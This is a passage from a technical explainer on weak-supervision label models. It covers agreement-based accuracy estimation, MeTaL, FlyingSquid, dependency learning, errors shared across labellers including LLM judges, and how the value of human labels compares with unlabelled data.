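| Genomics, LSTM | 58.52 | 58.99 | 0.47 |
| Pharmacogenomics, hand-designed | 57.23 | 60.83 | 3.60 |
| Pharmacogenomics, LSTM | 37.23 | 42.17 | 4.94 |

Ratner and colleagues report an average gain of 2.34 points, although the six gains in the table average 2.6. The news score with hand-designed features would have won the 2014 competition. Even if the scores had been equal, experts would not have had to order the rules.

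The gains are consistent, but they do not show that data programming settles disagreements between rules better than a fixed order does. If the label model rates every function as better than chance, the two methods can choose different labels only where votes conflict. In the news task, votes conflicted on 0.15% of all items, or about one in 200 of those with any vote. Most of the gain there probably came from the probabilities, which let the end model give less weight to labels from weaker rules. The LSTM's results on the news task fit this explanation, since precision rose from 37.68% to 47.47% while recall fell by about a point. The experiments also did not include a majority vote, which is a harder baseline to beat than a fixed order.

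### Solving for all the labellers at once

Arranged in a grid, the products from the three-labeller example look like a multiplication table:

| | Labeller 1 | Labeller 2 | Labeller 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1 | ? | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Labeller 2 | 0.48 | ? | 0.24 |
| Labeller 3 | 0.32 | 0.24 | ? |

Estimating the accuracies means finding the numbers (0.8, 0.6 and 0.4) whose multiplication table matches the known cells. The diagonal should hold 0.64, 0.36 and 0.16, but these values cannot be calculated from the votes because a labeller always agrees with itself. This kind of problem is called matrix completion. Ten labellers give 45 pairs for ten unknowns, so noise in any one pair affects the estimates less.

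Ratner, Hancock and colleagues (2018), in *Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision*, use this idea in MeTaL, one of the label models in the rule-repair experiments above. They replace raw agreement with covariance, which is the average product of two votes minus the product of their averages. This removes the agreement that two labellers would have simply because both favour the same class. For two classes and no abstentions, conditional independence gives

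Cov(v₁, v₂) = 4π(1 − π) (s₁ + t₁ − 1)(s₂ + t₂ − 1),

where π is the share of positive items, and s and t are each labeller's sensitivity and specificity. The three labellers that always vote −1 now have a covariance of zero. The method cannot grade them, but it no longer calls them perfect. For useful labellers, the covariances and the class balance give s + t, and the labeller's share of +1 votes then separates s from t.

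MeTaL can also handle labellers whose errors are related, as long as somebody supplies a list of the related pairs or estimates it. For this it uses the inverse of the covariance matrix. If the matrix included the hidden true label, its inverse would contain a zero for every pair of labellers with no direct link. The label is missing from the data, and leaving it out changes the inverse in a simple way. With Σ for the covariance matrix of the votes, each unlinked pair satisfies

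(Σ⁻¹)ᵢⱼ + zᵢzⱼ = 0,

where each labeller has one unknown number z. This is another multiplication table with gaps, and the gaps now include the linked pairs. For the three labellers above, the solution is z = 1.18, 0.50 and 0.25, and rescaling with the known class balance turns these back into 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

Even with many labellers, the accuracies may not have a unique solution. Suppose there are four, and labellers 1 and 2 are linked, as are labellers 3 and 4. The usable pairs are 1–3, 1–4, 2–3 and 2–4. Doubling the values for labellers 1 and 2 while halving those for 3 and 4 leaves all four products unchanged, so the products don't determine the accuracies. A fifth labeller with no links would fix this, because 1, 3 and 5 would then form a triangle of unlinked labellers. MeTaL checks for this problem by looking for a triangle, or a longer loop with an odd number of labellers, in each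 connected group of unlinked pairs.

The class balance can come from a small labelled sample or from prior knowledge. Ratner and colleagues also show how to estimate it from how often three independent labellers give each combination of votes. Counting majority-vote labels instead would give a biased estimate.

MeTaL's treatment of rules that vote for only one class raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 points on three tasks. Ratner and colleagues report that users write this kind of rule most often. MeTaL can also combine labellers that answer related questions, such as one that separates people from organisations and one that separates doctors from lawyers. Handling the questions jointly instead of separately added 1.3 points. MeTaL ran over 100 times faster than earlier methods based on Gibbs sampling, which estimate the parameters by drawing many random examples from the model. After one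 pass to compute the covariances, MeTaL's running time no longer depends on the number of items.

### Solving three labellers at a time

The square-root formula can also estimate the labellers' accuracies on its own. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) use it this way in FlyingSquid, the system described in *Fast and Three-rious*. For each labeller, the system picks two others that are independent of it and of each other, and calculates a. It repeats this for every valid triplet and takes the mean or median of the results. Fu and colleagues credit 2013 work on crowdsourcing with an equivalent method for workers who never abstain.

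Averaging over triplets is essential. When Fu and colleagues used a single random triplet for each labeller, performance fell by an average of 23.8 points. The best triplets did as well as the full method, but there is no obvious way to identify them without human labels.

FlyingSquid handles abstentions by turning each vote into a pair of numbers. A vote of +1 becomes (1, −1), a vote of −1 becomes (−1, 1), and an abstention becomes (1, 1) or (−1, −1) at random. The random entries cancel out on average, so the formula returns the share of all items the labeller gets right minus the share it gets wrong, which equals coverage × (2p − 1). A rule that votes on 30% of items with 90% accuracy scores 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and dividing by the known coverage recovers 0.8. When Fu and colleagues instead replaced abstentions with ordinary random votes, performance fell by 25.6 points.

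Whatever formula is used, accuracy estimates based on agreement are unreliable when the rules rarely vote on the same items. If two average rules from WRENCH's chemical–disease task vote independently, both will vote on only about 31 of 8,000 items, and their measured agreement rate will have a standard error of almost nine percentage points.

Fu and colleagues compared FlyingSquid with data programming. The scores below are the end models' F1, and the times are for fitting the label model:

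| Task | Data programming | FlyingSquid |
|---|---|---|
| Spouses in news articles | 44.7 in 7.5 seconds | 49.6 in 0.017 seconds |
| Spam in YouTube comments | 91.8 in 0.76 seconds | 92.3 in 0.014 seconds |
| Sentiment of tweets about the weather | 87.3 in 0.78 seconds | 88.9 in 0.15 seconds |
| Tennis rallies in video | 82.5 in 41.1 seconds | 82.8 in 0.199 seconds |

FlyingSquid was 170 times faster on average for the three text tasks, but the speed hardly matters to someone who fits a label model once and waits seven seconds. It matters more for video, where neighbouring frames usually have the same label and a model that accounts for this took 398 seconds on the tennis task. FlyingSquid is also fast enough to re-estimate accuracies continuously on recent items, so it can follow labellers whose accuracy changes over time. The tradeoff is that it assumes each labeller is equally accurate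 on both classes, and users have to supply the class balance or estimate it separately.

### How quickly does the error shrink?

The 2016 paper proves that unlabelled items can stand in for labelled ones, in the sense that the error falls at nearly the same rate as the collection grows. Suppose there are m labelling functions and the number of unlabelled items is at least

(356 / ε²) × log(m / 3ε).

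Then the expected squared error of the estimated accuracies, averaged over the functions, is at most ε². Apart from the logarithmic factor, halving ε takes four times as many items, as it does with human labels. The end model's excess loss also shrinks in proportion to ε, down to the error left by its own training procedure.

The rate is the same, but the number of items can be far larger. For 2,000 functions, the theorem requires about 313,000 unlabelled items to reduce the typical error to 10 percentage points, and about 40 million to reduce it to one point.

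It also comes with strict conditions:

- The model must be exactly right, including its assumptions that the functions are independent and the classes equally common.
- Every function must vote on 30% to 50% of items and be right in 80% to 90% of its votes.
- There must be at least 2,000 functions.
- Once the votes are known, the item's features must say nothing more about its label.

The paper's tasks had between 7 and 146 functions, so the theorem does not cover them. A more general version in the appendix allows other numbers of functions, but with these coverages and accuracies it still needs about 1,900 functions. Under these conditions, each item gets at least 600 votes on average, and at least 80% of the votes are right. The problem is then already easy, because a majority vote would almost never be wrong and anyone could measure a function's accuracy by comparing its votes with the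 majority.

The last condition is also awkward because, taken literally, it means that the text contains no information about the label when every function abstains. Those are the items on which an end model is supposed to be most useful.

Later proofs need far fewer labellers. The MeTaL paper shows that the error falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of unlabelled items, even for small sets of labellers. For independent labellers, Fu and colleagues bound FlyingSquid's error by a constant times

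(1 / a_min⁵) × √(m / n),

where a_min is the smallest absolute value of a among the labellers. They also prove that when labellers never abstain, no method can improve on the √(m / n) part by more than a constant factor. The first part can be enormous. The bound is 243 times larger if the weakest labeller is right 60% of the time than if it is right 80% of the time. This is a worst-case guarantee and real errors may be much smaller, but it fits the earlier example in which the formula divided by the agreement of two weak labellers.

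Both the 2016 theorem and the MeTaL guarantee for the end model assume that the label model describes the data correctly. Fu and colleagues drop this assumption, so their bound on the end model's error has an extra term for the mismatch between the label model and the data. Collecting more unlabelled items does not reduce that term, which can be large when labellers share mistakes that the label model does not account for.

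## What goes wrong when labellers make the same mistakes?

The agreement formula assumes that labellers make mistakes independently. If two of them make the same mistakes, they agree more often, and the formula counts the extra agreement as accuracy.

Take the labellers with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% again and change one number: the two weaker ones now agree on 74% of items instead of 62%. Their accuracies stay the same, and labeller 1's errors still have nothing to do with theirs. Let r be the share of items on which labellers 2 and 3 are both right. Then only labeller 2 is right on 0.8 − r of the items, and only labeller 3 on 0.7 − r. Together these make up the 26% on which they disagree, so

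(0.8 − r) + (0.7 − r) = 0.26,

which gives r = 0.62.

| Labellers 2 and 3 | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | 62% |
| Only labeller 2 right | 24% | 18% |
| Only labeller 3 right | 14% | 8% |
| Both wrong | 6% | 12% |

### Wrong accuracies and double counting

The agreement products for the pairs 1–2 and 1–3 are still 0.48 and 0.32, but the product for 2–3 has risen from 0.24 to 0.48. The formula now gives

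a₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.48) = 0.57,
a₂ = √(0.48 × 0.48 / 0.32) = 0.85,
a₃ = √(0.32 × 0.48 / 0.48) = 0.57,

or accuracies of 78%, 92% and 78%. The best labeller is now tied for worst.

Suppose labeller 1 votes +1 on an item and the other two vote −1. If the classes are equally common, the true odds in favour of +1 are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.12 / 0.62) = 1.74 to 1,

a probability of 64%. The fitted model multiplies three separate factors instead:

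(0.78 / 0.22) × (0.08 / 0.92) × (0.22 / 0.78) = 0.08 to 1,

a probability of about 8%.

Both double counting and wrong accuracies contribute to this error. If the accuracies were correct but the errors were still treated as independent, the odds would be 9 × (0.2/0.8) × (0.3/0.7) = 0.96 to 1, or 49%. Double counting alone therefore lowers the probability from 64% to 49%, and the wrong accuracies lower it further to 8%. Measuring each labeller against human labels corrects the accuracies but not the double counting. To correct the double counting, labellers 2 and 3 should get weights of 1.23 and 0.42, instead of the 1.39 and 0.85 that would be right for the same accuracies if their errors were independent.

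The fitted model's labels are right 85.4% of the time, compared with 90% for labeller 1 alone. The model is also overconfident. When all three labellers agree, it estimates a 0.6% chance of error, but the actual error rate is 2.1%.

The label matrix alone cannot reveal this problem, because independent labellers with accuracies of 78%, 92% and 78% would produce every pattern of votes exactly as often as these three do. A few human labels would expose it if they covered items where labeller 1 disagrees with both of the others, which are 17% of the total. If a person labels ten of those items, labeller 1 should be right on about six. Under the fitted model, it would be right on fewer than one.

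### Can the votes reveal a shared error?

A fourth labeller makes it possible to detect that something is wrong. If all four make independent errors, multiplying the agreement of any two by the agreement of the other two always gives a₁a₂a₃a₄. Add a labeller that is right 80% of the time and makes its own mistakes. The three ways of splitting the panel into pairs now give:

- pairs 1–2 and 3–4: 0.48 × 0.24 = 0.115
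- pairs 1–3 and 2–4: 0.32 × 0.36 = 0.115
- pairs 1–4 and 2–3: 0.48 × 0.48 = 0.230

The mismatch shows that some pair of labellers shares errors, but the pair could be 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. A panel with accuracies of 78%, 92%, 78% and 71%, in which labellers 1 and 4 share errors, would produce exactly the same votes. Adding a fifth labeller with independent errors makes it possible to identify the pair. The mismatch then disappears when labeller 2 or 3 is left out but remains when 1 or 4 is left out, so labellers 2 and 3 are the ones that share errors.

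Doctors face the same problem when they compare diagnostic tests and have no perfect test to check them against. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, with tests 1 and 2 sharing errors among diseased patients. They fitted a model that assumed independence and looked for pairs whose observed correlation did not match the model's. Over 504 combinations of settings, with 1,000 datasets each, the standard checks flagged the right pair only 10% to 12% of the time. They flagged tests 3 and 4, which did not share errors, 50% to 65% of the time, probably largely because a correlation between tests 1 and 2 is hard to distinguish from one between tests 3 and 4. In about a quarter to a third of the datasets, the checks found nothing wrong with the model overall. The model typically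 overestimated the sensitivity of the correlated tests, with a median error of 9 percentage points and a worst-case error of about 40.

The independent model can still be useful. Another simulation, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (2023), also found biased estimates, but they were much better than estimates from treating one imperfect test as the truth.

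### Writing dependence into the label model

The label model can account for shared errors if someone specifies which labellers share them. With four labellers, of which 2 and 3 are known to be linked, FlyingSquid would skip the triplets that contain both. Labellers 1, 2 and 4 give a₁ = √(0.48 × 0.48 / 0.36) = 0.8, which is correct. For cases where the links are unknown, Chen and colleagues bound the bias they cause and reduce it by taking a median over triplets.

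Data programming has a more general tool. The label model becomes a factor graph, in which a set of scoring functions called factors decides how probable each combination of votes and true label is:

P(votes, Y) = (1/Z) × exp(θ₁h₁ + θ₂h₂ + …).

Each factor h checks for one pattern, and its weight θ, learned from the label matrix, makes that pattern more or less common. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The basic factor for accuracy is vⱼY, the product from the agreement identity. Ratner and colleagues add four kinds of relation that they often saw between users' labelling functions:

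| Relation | Example | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Two near-identical keyword rules | +1 if the two functions give the same output |
| Fixing | "not worth" corrects "worth" | +1 if the first is wrong and the second right; −1 if the second votes when the first abstains |
| Reinforcing | "highly recommend" backs up "recommend" | +1 if both are right; −1 if the second votes when the first abstains |
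| Exclusive | One rule needs the gene named first, the other the disease | −1 if both vote |

The user specifies the relation, and the software learns its strength. In the three-labeller example, a "similar" factor for labellers 2 and 3 would account for their extra agreement, and their accuracy factors would then yield the corrected weights of 1.23 and 0.42. But three labellers are too few to learn this from votes alone, because their votes give only three agreement rates from which to estimate four unknowns.

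Ratner and colleagues report that supplying such relations raised F1 by 2.3 points on a task that used 12 labelling functions to find mentions of diseases in text. They also prove that, as the number of unlabelled items grows, the error still shrinks at the same rate if the listed relations are correct and the label can be inferred reliably from the votes.

### Finding the links without labels

Users rarely know every relation between their rules. This is one reason for the shift that Zhang and colleagues describe, from asking users for these relations to learning them from the votes. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (Bach, He and colleagues, 2017) describes a project in which almost every rule that checked a word was paired with one that checked the word's dictionary form. The two forms were often identical, which made the rules duplicates and significantly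 degraded performance.

In extreme cases, a label model can mistake duplicated votes for the truth. Suppose five labellers copy the same coin flip, and five others are right 99% of the time with independent errors. A model that assumes all ten are independent can treat the coin as the truth and the good labellers as random, which gives each row of votes a probability of 1 in 64. If it treats the good labellers as accurate instead, a typical row has a probability of about 1 in 85. The first explanation fits better, so the model estimates that the copies are 100% accurate and the good labellers 50%.

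Bach and colleagues look for links between labelling functions by predicting each function's vote, one at a time, from the others' votes, averaging over the unknown true label. If function 3's vote helps to predict function 2's beyond what the label explains, the two are probably linked. A penalty pushes the weights of most possible links to zero, and the method keeps the links whose weights stay above a threshold. For 100 functions, this took 15 seconds, compared with over 40 minutes for fitting every possible link at once.

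The method provably finds the right links if three conditions hold:

- The true pattern of links is one that the model can represent.
- No real link is weaker than some minimum strength.
- Each function's vote adds information about the links that the other votes do not contain.

If all links are between pairs of functions, the number of unlabelled items needed then grows no faster than n log n, where n is the number of functions. It grew more slowly in simulations with accurate functions, where the method succeeded reliably with about 750 × d × log n items. Here d is one more than the largest number of links any function has, so 100 functions with at most one link each need roughly 6,900 items.

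Varma, Sala and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models*, start from the inverse covariance matrix that MeTaL uses. To estimate the list of linked pairs that MeTaL needs, they split the matrix into two parts:

Σ⁻¹ = K − zzᵀ.

Off its diagonal, K is non-zero for linked pairs and zero everywhere else. The other part, zzᵀ, is the multiplication table that MeTaL solves, with no entries missing. An algorithm called robust principal component analysis searches for the split in which K has few links and zzᵀ is simple. When one strongly correlated group dominates the panel, the number of items needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of labellers.

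The guarantee that this split is unique needs many labellers. If each labeller has at most d links, it requires at least 41d² of them, even when all are equally accurate and equally correlated. That means 41 labellers for d = 1 and 164 for d = 2. The real tasks that Varma and colleagues tested had between 3 and 33, so the theorem covers none of them. The results have to stand on their own:

| Task | Functions | F1 assuming independence | F1 with links from Bach and colleagues | F1 with links from Varma and colleagues |
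|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease mentions | 233 | 66.3 | 68.9 | – |
| Electronic device polarity | 12 | 88.1 | 88.7 | – |
| Chemical–disease relations | 33 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 56.8 |
| Bone tumours in X-rays | 17 | 67.3 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Action or romance films | 5 | 58.8 | 60.2 | 62.7 |
| People in photographs | 3 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 63.9 |

Learned links never made results worse in these comparisons, and many of them make sense. For the bone tumours, Varma and colleagues' method found one group of rules that all measured the sharpness of the tumour's edge and another that all described its shape. The photograph task is harder to interpret because it has three rules, and unless they often abstain, their votes contain no evidence about which pair is linked. The method may have done well there by chance, or because its preference for simple structures happened to suit the task.

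### When modelling the links makes things worse

In *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models* (2021), Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski tested whether more complete lists of links between labelling functions lead to better classifiers. They wrote 135 keyword rules for the sentiment of film reviews and used 85 for telling professors' biographies from teachers'. They then used the true labels to rank the possible links and added them to the label model, strongest first. This is a generous test, since real users of weak supervision cannot rank links that way.

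For film reviews, adding the strongest 5 or 15 links raised the end model's ROC-AUC by less than half a point. ROC-AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a random positive item a higher score than a random negative one. Adding more links made the end model worse, by up to 4 points on one dataset and 8 on the other, even though the added links still made sense to a human reader, such as the one between "special" and "not special". Links found by the method of Bach and colleagues also led to worse results than ignoring dependence.

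Rühling Cachay and colleagues suspect that the rules were already close to independent, so the extra weights mostly fitted noise. They also prove that the label model's probability for an item can move by up to half the total change in the accuracy weights plus a quarter of the total weight on the links. Each unnecessary link therefore adds room for error. Fixing and reinforcing links are riskier than "similar" ones because they directly add evidence for one label. A "similar" link does not depend on the true label, so it cancels out when the model labels an item and can affect the result only through the accuracy weights.

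Two datasets with keyword rules are not enough to settle the question, and AI judges may be a better case for modelling links between labellers. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, combined the yes-or-no verdicts of six language models. An Ising model gives each pair of judges a weight for voting yes together. They compared two versions of this model against a weighted vote that assumes the judges are independent, and fitted all three without human labels.

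| Task | Weighted vote | Ising, same links in both classes | Ising, different links in each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage to a question | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Correctness of a summary | 61% | 64% | 68% |

The last version can use the pattern of agreement itself as evidence. In an idealised example from the paper, each judge votes yes half the time on both good and bad outputs, so a single vote gives no information about quality. But most of the judges vote the same way on good outputs and split on bad ones. A model that uses this difference becomes almost perfectly accurate as the panel grows, while one that assumes the judges are independent can't extract anything from the votes.

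The six judges formed only 15 pairs, and every pair could be compared on at least 1,000 items. The 135 keyword rules form 9,045 pairs, and in many of them the two rules rarely vote on the same review. That difference could explain why modelling links helped with the judges and hurt with the keyword rules. The 2023 medical simulation study also recommends modelling dependence among diseased patients even when researchers are unsure it exists, because with a handful of tests this reduces precision only slightly. Rühling Cachay and colleagues advise starting without links and using a small human-labelled set to check whether adding them helps.

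### The error that every labeller shares

No method based on votes can find a mistake that all the labellers make. Suppose a panel of judges is meant to pass good answers, but every judge instead responds to whether the answer looks thorough, which we can call Z. If the judges' errors are independent once Z is known, the agreement derivation still works with Z in place of the true label Y. The formula then correctly estimates how often each judge matches Z, but developers will read the result as how often it matches Y.

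If Z differs from Y on a share e of items, and each judge matches Z equally often on those items as on the rest, the judge's real value of a is the estimated value multiplied by (1 − 2e). For example, if e were 10%, three judges with estimated accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% based on their agreement would really be right 82%, 74% and 66% of the time. Adding a perfect judge would not help, because the label model would count the items where Z is wrong as that judge's errors and estimate its accuracy at 90%.

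*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by modelling several hidden influences on AI judges' scores, one for quality and others for distractions such as length. The scores are enough to separate these influences, but not to identify which one is quality. By default, CARE treats the influence with the strongest effect across all the judges as quality, so it selects length if the judges respond more strongly to length than to quality. When the default seems doubtful, CARE can use a small set of human ratings instead.

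Judges do share errors of this kind. Zhao and colleagues gave judges a worthless answer consisting only of "Thought process:", along with the correct answer for comparison. A majority vote accepted the worthless answer 67% of the time. CARE never accepted it, but still accepted four of the six worthless answers they tried 37% to 50% of the time.

Human labels can expose a shared error, and the number needed depends mostly on how common the error is. If it affects a share e of items, a random sample needs about 3/e labels for a 95% chance of including at least one case. Finding one wrong label is weak evidence of a shared error, because labellers also make mistakes independently. If their errors are independent, the panel rated at 90%, 80% and 70% should be wrong on 1.2% of the items on which all three agree. A shared error raises that rate, so unanimous items are a good place to look for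 one.

| Items affected by the shared error | Random labels for a 95% chance of seeing one case | Errors among unanimous items | Unanimous items to label for a roughly 90% chance of detecting the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 11.0% | 50 |
| 5% | 59 | 6.1% | 110 |
| 1% | 299 | 2.2% | 1,400 |

The last column allows at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. Finding rare shared errors this way takes many labels, but testing a specific suspicion takes far fewer. Someone who thinks the judges are too lenient on long answers can label a few dozen long answers that every judge passed. This check works only if the people labelling them are not also too lenient on long answers.

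## How many unlabelled items is one human label worth?

When labellers make independent errors, one human label is worth only a few unlabelled items. For the three labellers that are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, it improves the estimated accuracies about as much as four unlabelled items. But if the two weaker labellers share errors that the label model doesn't account for, as in the last section, about ten human labels give estimates as good as any number of unlabelled items would.

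Chen and colleagues worked out the theory behind both cases. They estimate each labeller's accuracy either from human labels or with the square-root formula, using two other labellers picked at random. In both cases, the label model combines the votes with Bayes' rule as if the labellers' errors were independent. They assume that every labeller votes on every item, that the class balance is known, and that each labeller shares errors with at most one other.

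### Four parts of the error

Chen and colleagues measure error by the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log(q), where q is the probability that the label model gives to the true label. They split it into four parts:

average loss = H(Y | v) − N + Σ I(vᵢ; vⱼ | Y) + Σ KLⱼ.

- H(Y | v) is the uncertainty about the true label that would remain even if the label model were perfect. Only better labellers, or more of them, can reduce it.
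- N is the noise from measuring how often each pattern of votes occurs in a limited sample. It shrinks to zero as the sample grows.
- I(vᵢ; vⱼ | Y) is the mutual information between two linked labellers, or how much one vote reveals about the other once the true label is known. It is the cost of double counting, and better accuracy estimates do not reduce it.
- KLⱼ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far labeller j's estimated accuracy is from its true accuracy. This is where human labels and agreement give different results.

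In the example with shared errors, double counting adds 0.05 to the loss. The agreement formula also gives the wrong accuracies, which adds another 0.145 however many unlabelled items there are.

With human labels, the loss from wrong accuracies shrinks to zero as the number of labels n grows. The estimate of a labeller's accuracy a has a variance of (1 − a²)/n, and the divergence is roughly that variance divided by 2(1 − a²). The factor 1 − a² cancels, so each labeller adds about 1/(2n) to the loss, and m labellers add m/(2n). For three labellers, the loss falls to 0.145 at about ten labels, though this figure is rough because the approximation is meant for large samples.

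### Why more unlabelled data does not remove the bias

Suppose there are ten labellers, including three linked pairs. For each of the four unlinked labellers, the other two in the triplet are linked to each other 8% of the time. Their extra agreement is in the formula's denominator, so the estimate is then too low. For a linked labeller, the triplet includes its partner 22% of the time, and the estimate is then usually too high. More unlabelled items make the agreement rates more precise but do not change how often a triplet contains a linked pair. Averaging over all the triplets reduces the noise but does not remove the bias.

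With d links among m labellers, Chen and colleagues prove that the remaining loss from wrong accuracies is at most

c × ε × d/m.

Here ε is the largest excess agreement between two linked labellers (0.48 − 0.24 = 0.24 in the three-labeller example), and c depends on how good the labellers are. The real loss may be much smaller than this upper bound. When few labellers are linked, the same paper's lower bound is of order d²/m³. Doubling both the labellers and the links halves the lower bound but leaves the upper bound unchanged.

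Knowing some of the links helps because the formula can then avoid those pairs of labellers. If users identify two of the three links among the ten labellers, d/m in the bound falls from 0.30 to 0.17.

### The data value ratio

Chen and colleagues define the data value ratio as

V(n) = n / f(n),

where f(n) is the smallest number of human labels that gives an error at least as low as n unlabelled items do. If the label model is right, both errors shrink in proportion to 1/n, so the ratio is roughly constant. In simulations with ten labellers and no links, it stayed below 5. Fu and colleagues prove something similar for the end model, whose error falls at the same rate with FlyingSquid's labels as with human ones.

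If the label model leaves out a link, the error from unlabelled data stops falling at some level B. Human labels reach that level once m/(2n) = B, and from then on extra unlabelled items add nothing. The ratio still grows, because n grows while f(n) stays the same. For the three labellers:

| Unlabelled items | Human labels that match them if errors are independent | Human labels that match them if labellers 2 and 3 share errors |
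|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 260 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 2,600 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 26,000 | 10 |

With shared errors, one human label is worth 100 unlabelled items in the top row and 10,000 in the bottom row. A single exchange rate is therefore misleading without the amount of unlabelled data.

### Taking the median

Taking the median over all possible triplets, instead of using a random one, removes much of this bias.

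Suppose ten labellers form five linked pairs. Each labeller's accuracy can be estimated using any two of the other nine, which gives 36 estimates. Eight of these use the labeller's own partner and are too high. Four use two labellers who are linked to each other and are too low. The other 24 are correct, so the median is correct too, whereas a mean would include all 12 wrong estimates.

Chen and colleagues prove that the median removes the bias if there are more than five labellers, fewer than (m − 1)(m − 2)/4 links and enough unlabelled items. If each labeller has at most one link, any panel of six or more meets the limit on links. With too few items, sampling noise can change the order of the estimates. The number of items needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is now the excess agreement of the weakest link, so a link half as strong requires about four times as many items.

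The assumption of one link per labeller is harder to meet. If five of the ten labellers share the same error, then for each of those five, 26 of the 36 pairs of other labellers include another member of the group, so the median is wrong as well.

### Forty thousand film reviews

To test this on real data, Chen and colleagues wrote 12 rules that each use one word to judge the sentiment of a film review. Six of the words, such as "love" and "excellent", count as positive, and the other six, such as "worst" and "could", count as negative. A positive-word rule votes +1 if its word appears and −1 if it does not, and a negative-word rule does the reverse. They estimated each rule's accuracy separately for each class, using up to 40,000 reviews, and tested the resulting labels on another 10,000.

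With all 40,000 reviews, the F1 scores were:

| Source of the accuracies | F1 |
|---|---|
| Agreement alone | 64.81 |
| Agreement with the median correction | 68.12 |
| Human labels | 71.79 |

The median closed nearly half of the gap. Chen and colleagues had expected it to fall short, because real rules have many small dependencies instead of a few clear ones. The losses had levelled off by 40,000 reviews, so more reviews would probably not have closed the rest.

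Far fewer human labels than unlabelled reviews were needed to reach the same score. The corrected agreement estimates from all 40,000 reviews score 68.12 on their own, and the last column below combines them with the human labels.

| Human labels | Labels alone | Labels and agreement combined |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 64.70 | 67.06 |
| 80 | 67.65 | 68.81 |
| 120 | 68.92 | 69.64 |
| 200 | 69.97 | 70.41 |
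| 400 | 70.81 | 71.04 |

Forty labels did about as well as 40,000 reviews without the correction, which makes one label worth about 1,000 reviews. With the correction, it takes between 80 and 120 labels to match the reviews, so each label is worth 330 to 500 of them. (These ratios use F1, while the theory uses the cross-entropy loss.)

Going from 400 labels to 40,000 adds only one more point, because a few hundred labels are enough to estimate the two accuracies of each of the 12 rules. Most of the remaining error comes from the rules themselves and from double counting.

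This is one dataset, and its rules suit human labels unusually well. The rules never abstain, so each labelled review checks all 12 of them, whereas rules with low coverage would need many more labels. Chen and colleagues also picked words they had found to be predictive, and many real sets of rules are worse.

### Combining the two estimates

The simplest way to combine the estimates is a weighted average,

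a = α × (estimate from agreement) + (1 − α) × (estimate from labels).

The labelled estimate is noisy when there are few labels, and the agreement estimate may be biased. If their sampling errors are independent, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

α = s² / (s² + u² + b²),

where s² is the variance of the labelled estimate, u² is the variance of the agreement estimate and b is its bias. For labeller 1 in the three-labeller example, with 1,000 unlabelled items, this gives:

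| Human labels | Weight on agreement if errors are independent | Weight on agreement if labellers 2 and 3 share errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 39% |
| 100 | 59% | 6% |

So labels should dominate once their sampling error is smaller than the bias from shared errors, and here 100 labels are more than enough. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations: the combination beat both of its parts when there were unmodelled links, and otherwise did about as well as agreement alone.

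In practice nobody knows b, so they use a rule that Green and colleagues published in the journal *Forest Science* in 2005. It sets the weight on the labels to

max(0, 1 − r/D),

where D measures the gap between the two sets of estimates relative to the sampling noise in the labelled set, and r is a constant between 0 and 2(m − 2). If sampling noise could explain the gap, agreement gets most of the weight. As labels accumulate, the noise shrinks, D grows and the labels take over.

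Green and colleagues prove that the combination is more accurate on average than the labels alone if the estimates from labels follow a bell curve with known variances. Chen and colleagues have to estimate the variances, so the proof does not strictly apply, but the combination was still more accurate than the labels alone in every row of the film-review table. The proof does not cover the comparison with agreement alone, and with 40 labels the combination scored 67.06, about a point below the corrected agreement estimate. Someone with only a few dozen labels may be better off saving them to check the result.

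### Limiting each labeller's error

Some methods avoid double counting by not using a probabilistic model of the votes. They use human labels only to bound each labeller's error rate, then choose the labels with the lowest worst-case error under those bounds.

Balsubramani and Freund (2015) give a small example in *Optimally Combining Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data*. Three labellers vote on three items, and each labeller is wrong on exactly one. If every item gets a 2–1 vote, each item has at least one wrong vote. There are only three wrong votes, so each item has exactly one and the majority is always right. If the labellers instead agree on every item, they are all wrong on the same one, and no way of combining their votes helps. The error rates are the same in both cases, but we can tell the cases apart from the votes, without any human labels.

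They turn this into a game. The predictor gives each item a label from −1 to +1, with intermediate values expressing doubt. An adversary then chooses the true labels to make the predictor's error as large as possible, but must keep each labeller's *a* above a limit set from human labels. The predictor's best strategy is to give each labeller a weight of zero or more, add up the weighted votes, and clip the total to between −1 and +1. Finding the weights is a convex optimisation problem, so a computer can solve it efficiently. The solution also gives an upper bound on the error, which holds whatever mistakes the labellers share, as long as the limits are correct.

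The optimal weights can favour less accurate labellers. In another example, three labellers are each wrong on two of six items, with no overlap between their errors, and three more are each wrong on only one item, the same one for all three. A majority vote of all six labellers gets that item wrong. The optimal weights are 1 for each of the weaker labellers and 0 for each of the stronger ones, which gives no errors.

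The method's weakness is that its limits, to be safe, must allow for sampling error in every labeller's measured accuracy at once. For ten labellers and 95% confidence, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) gives an allowance of about 17 percentage points with 100 human labels. A labeller measured at 80% then has to be treated as only 63% accurate, which weakens the guarantee. Reducing the allowance to 1.7 points takes 10,000 labels.

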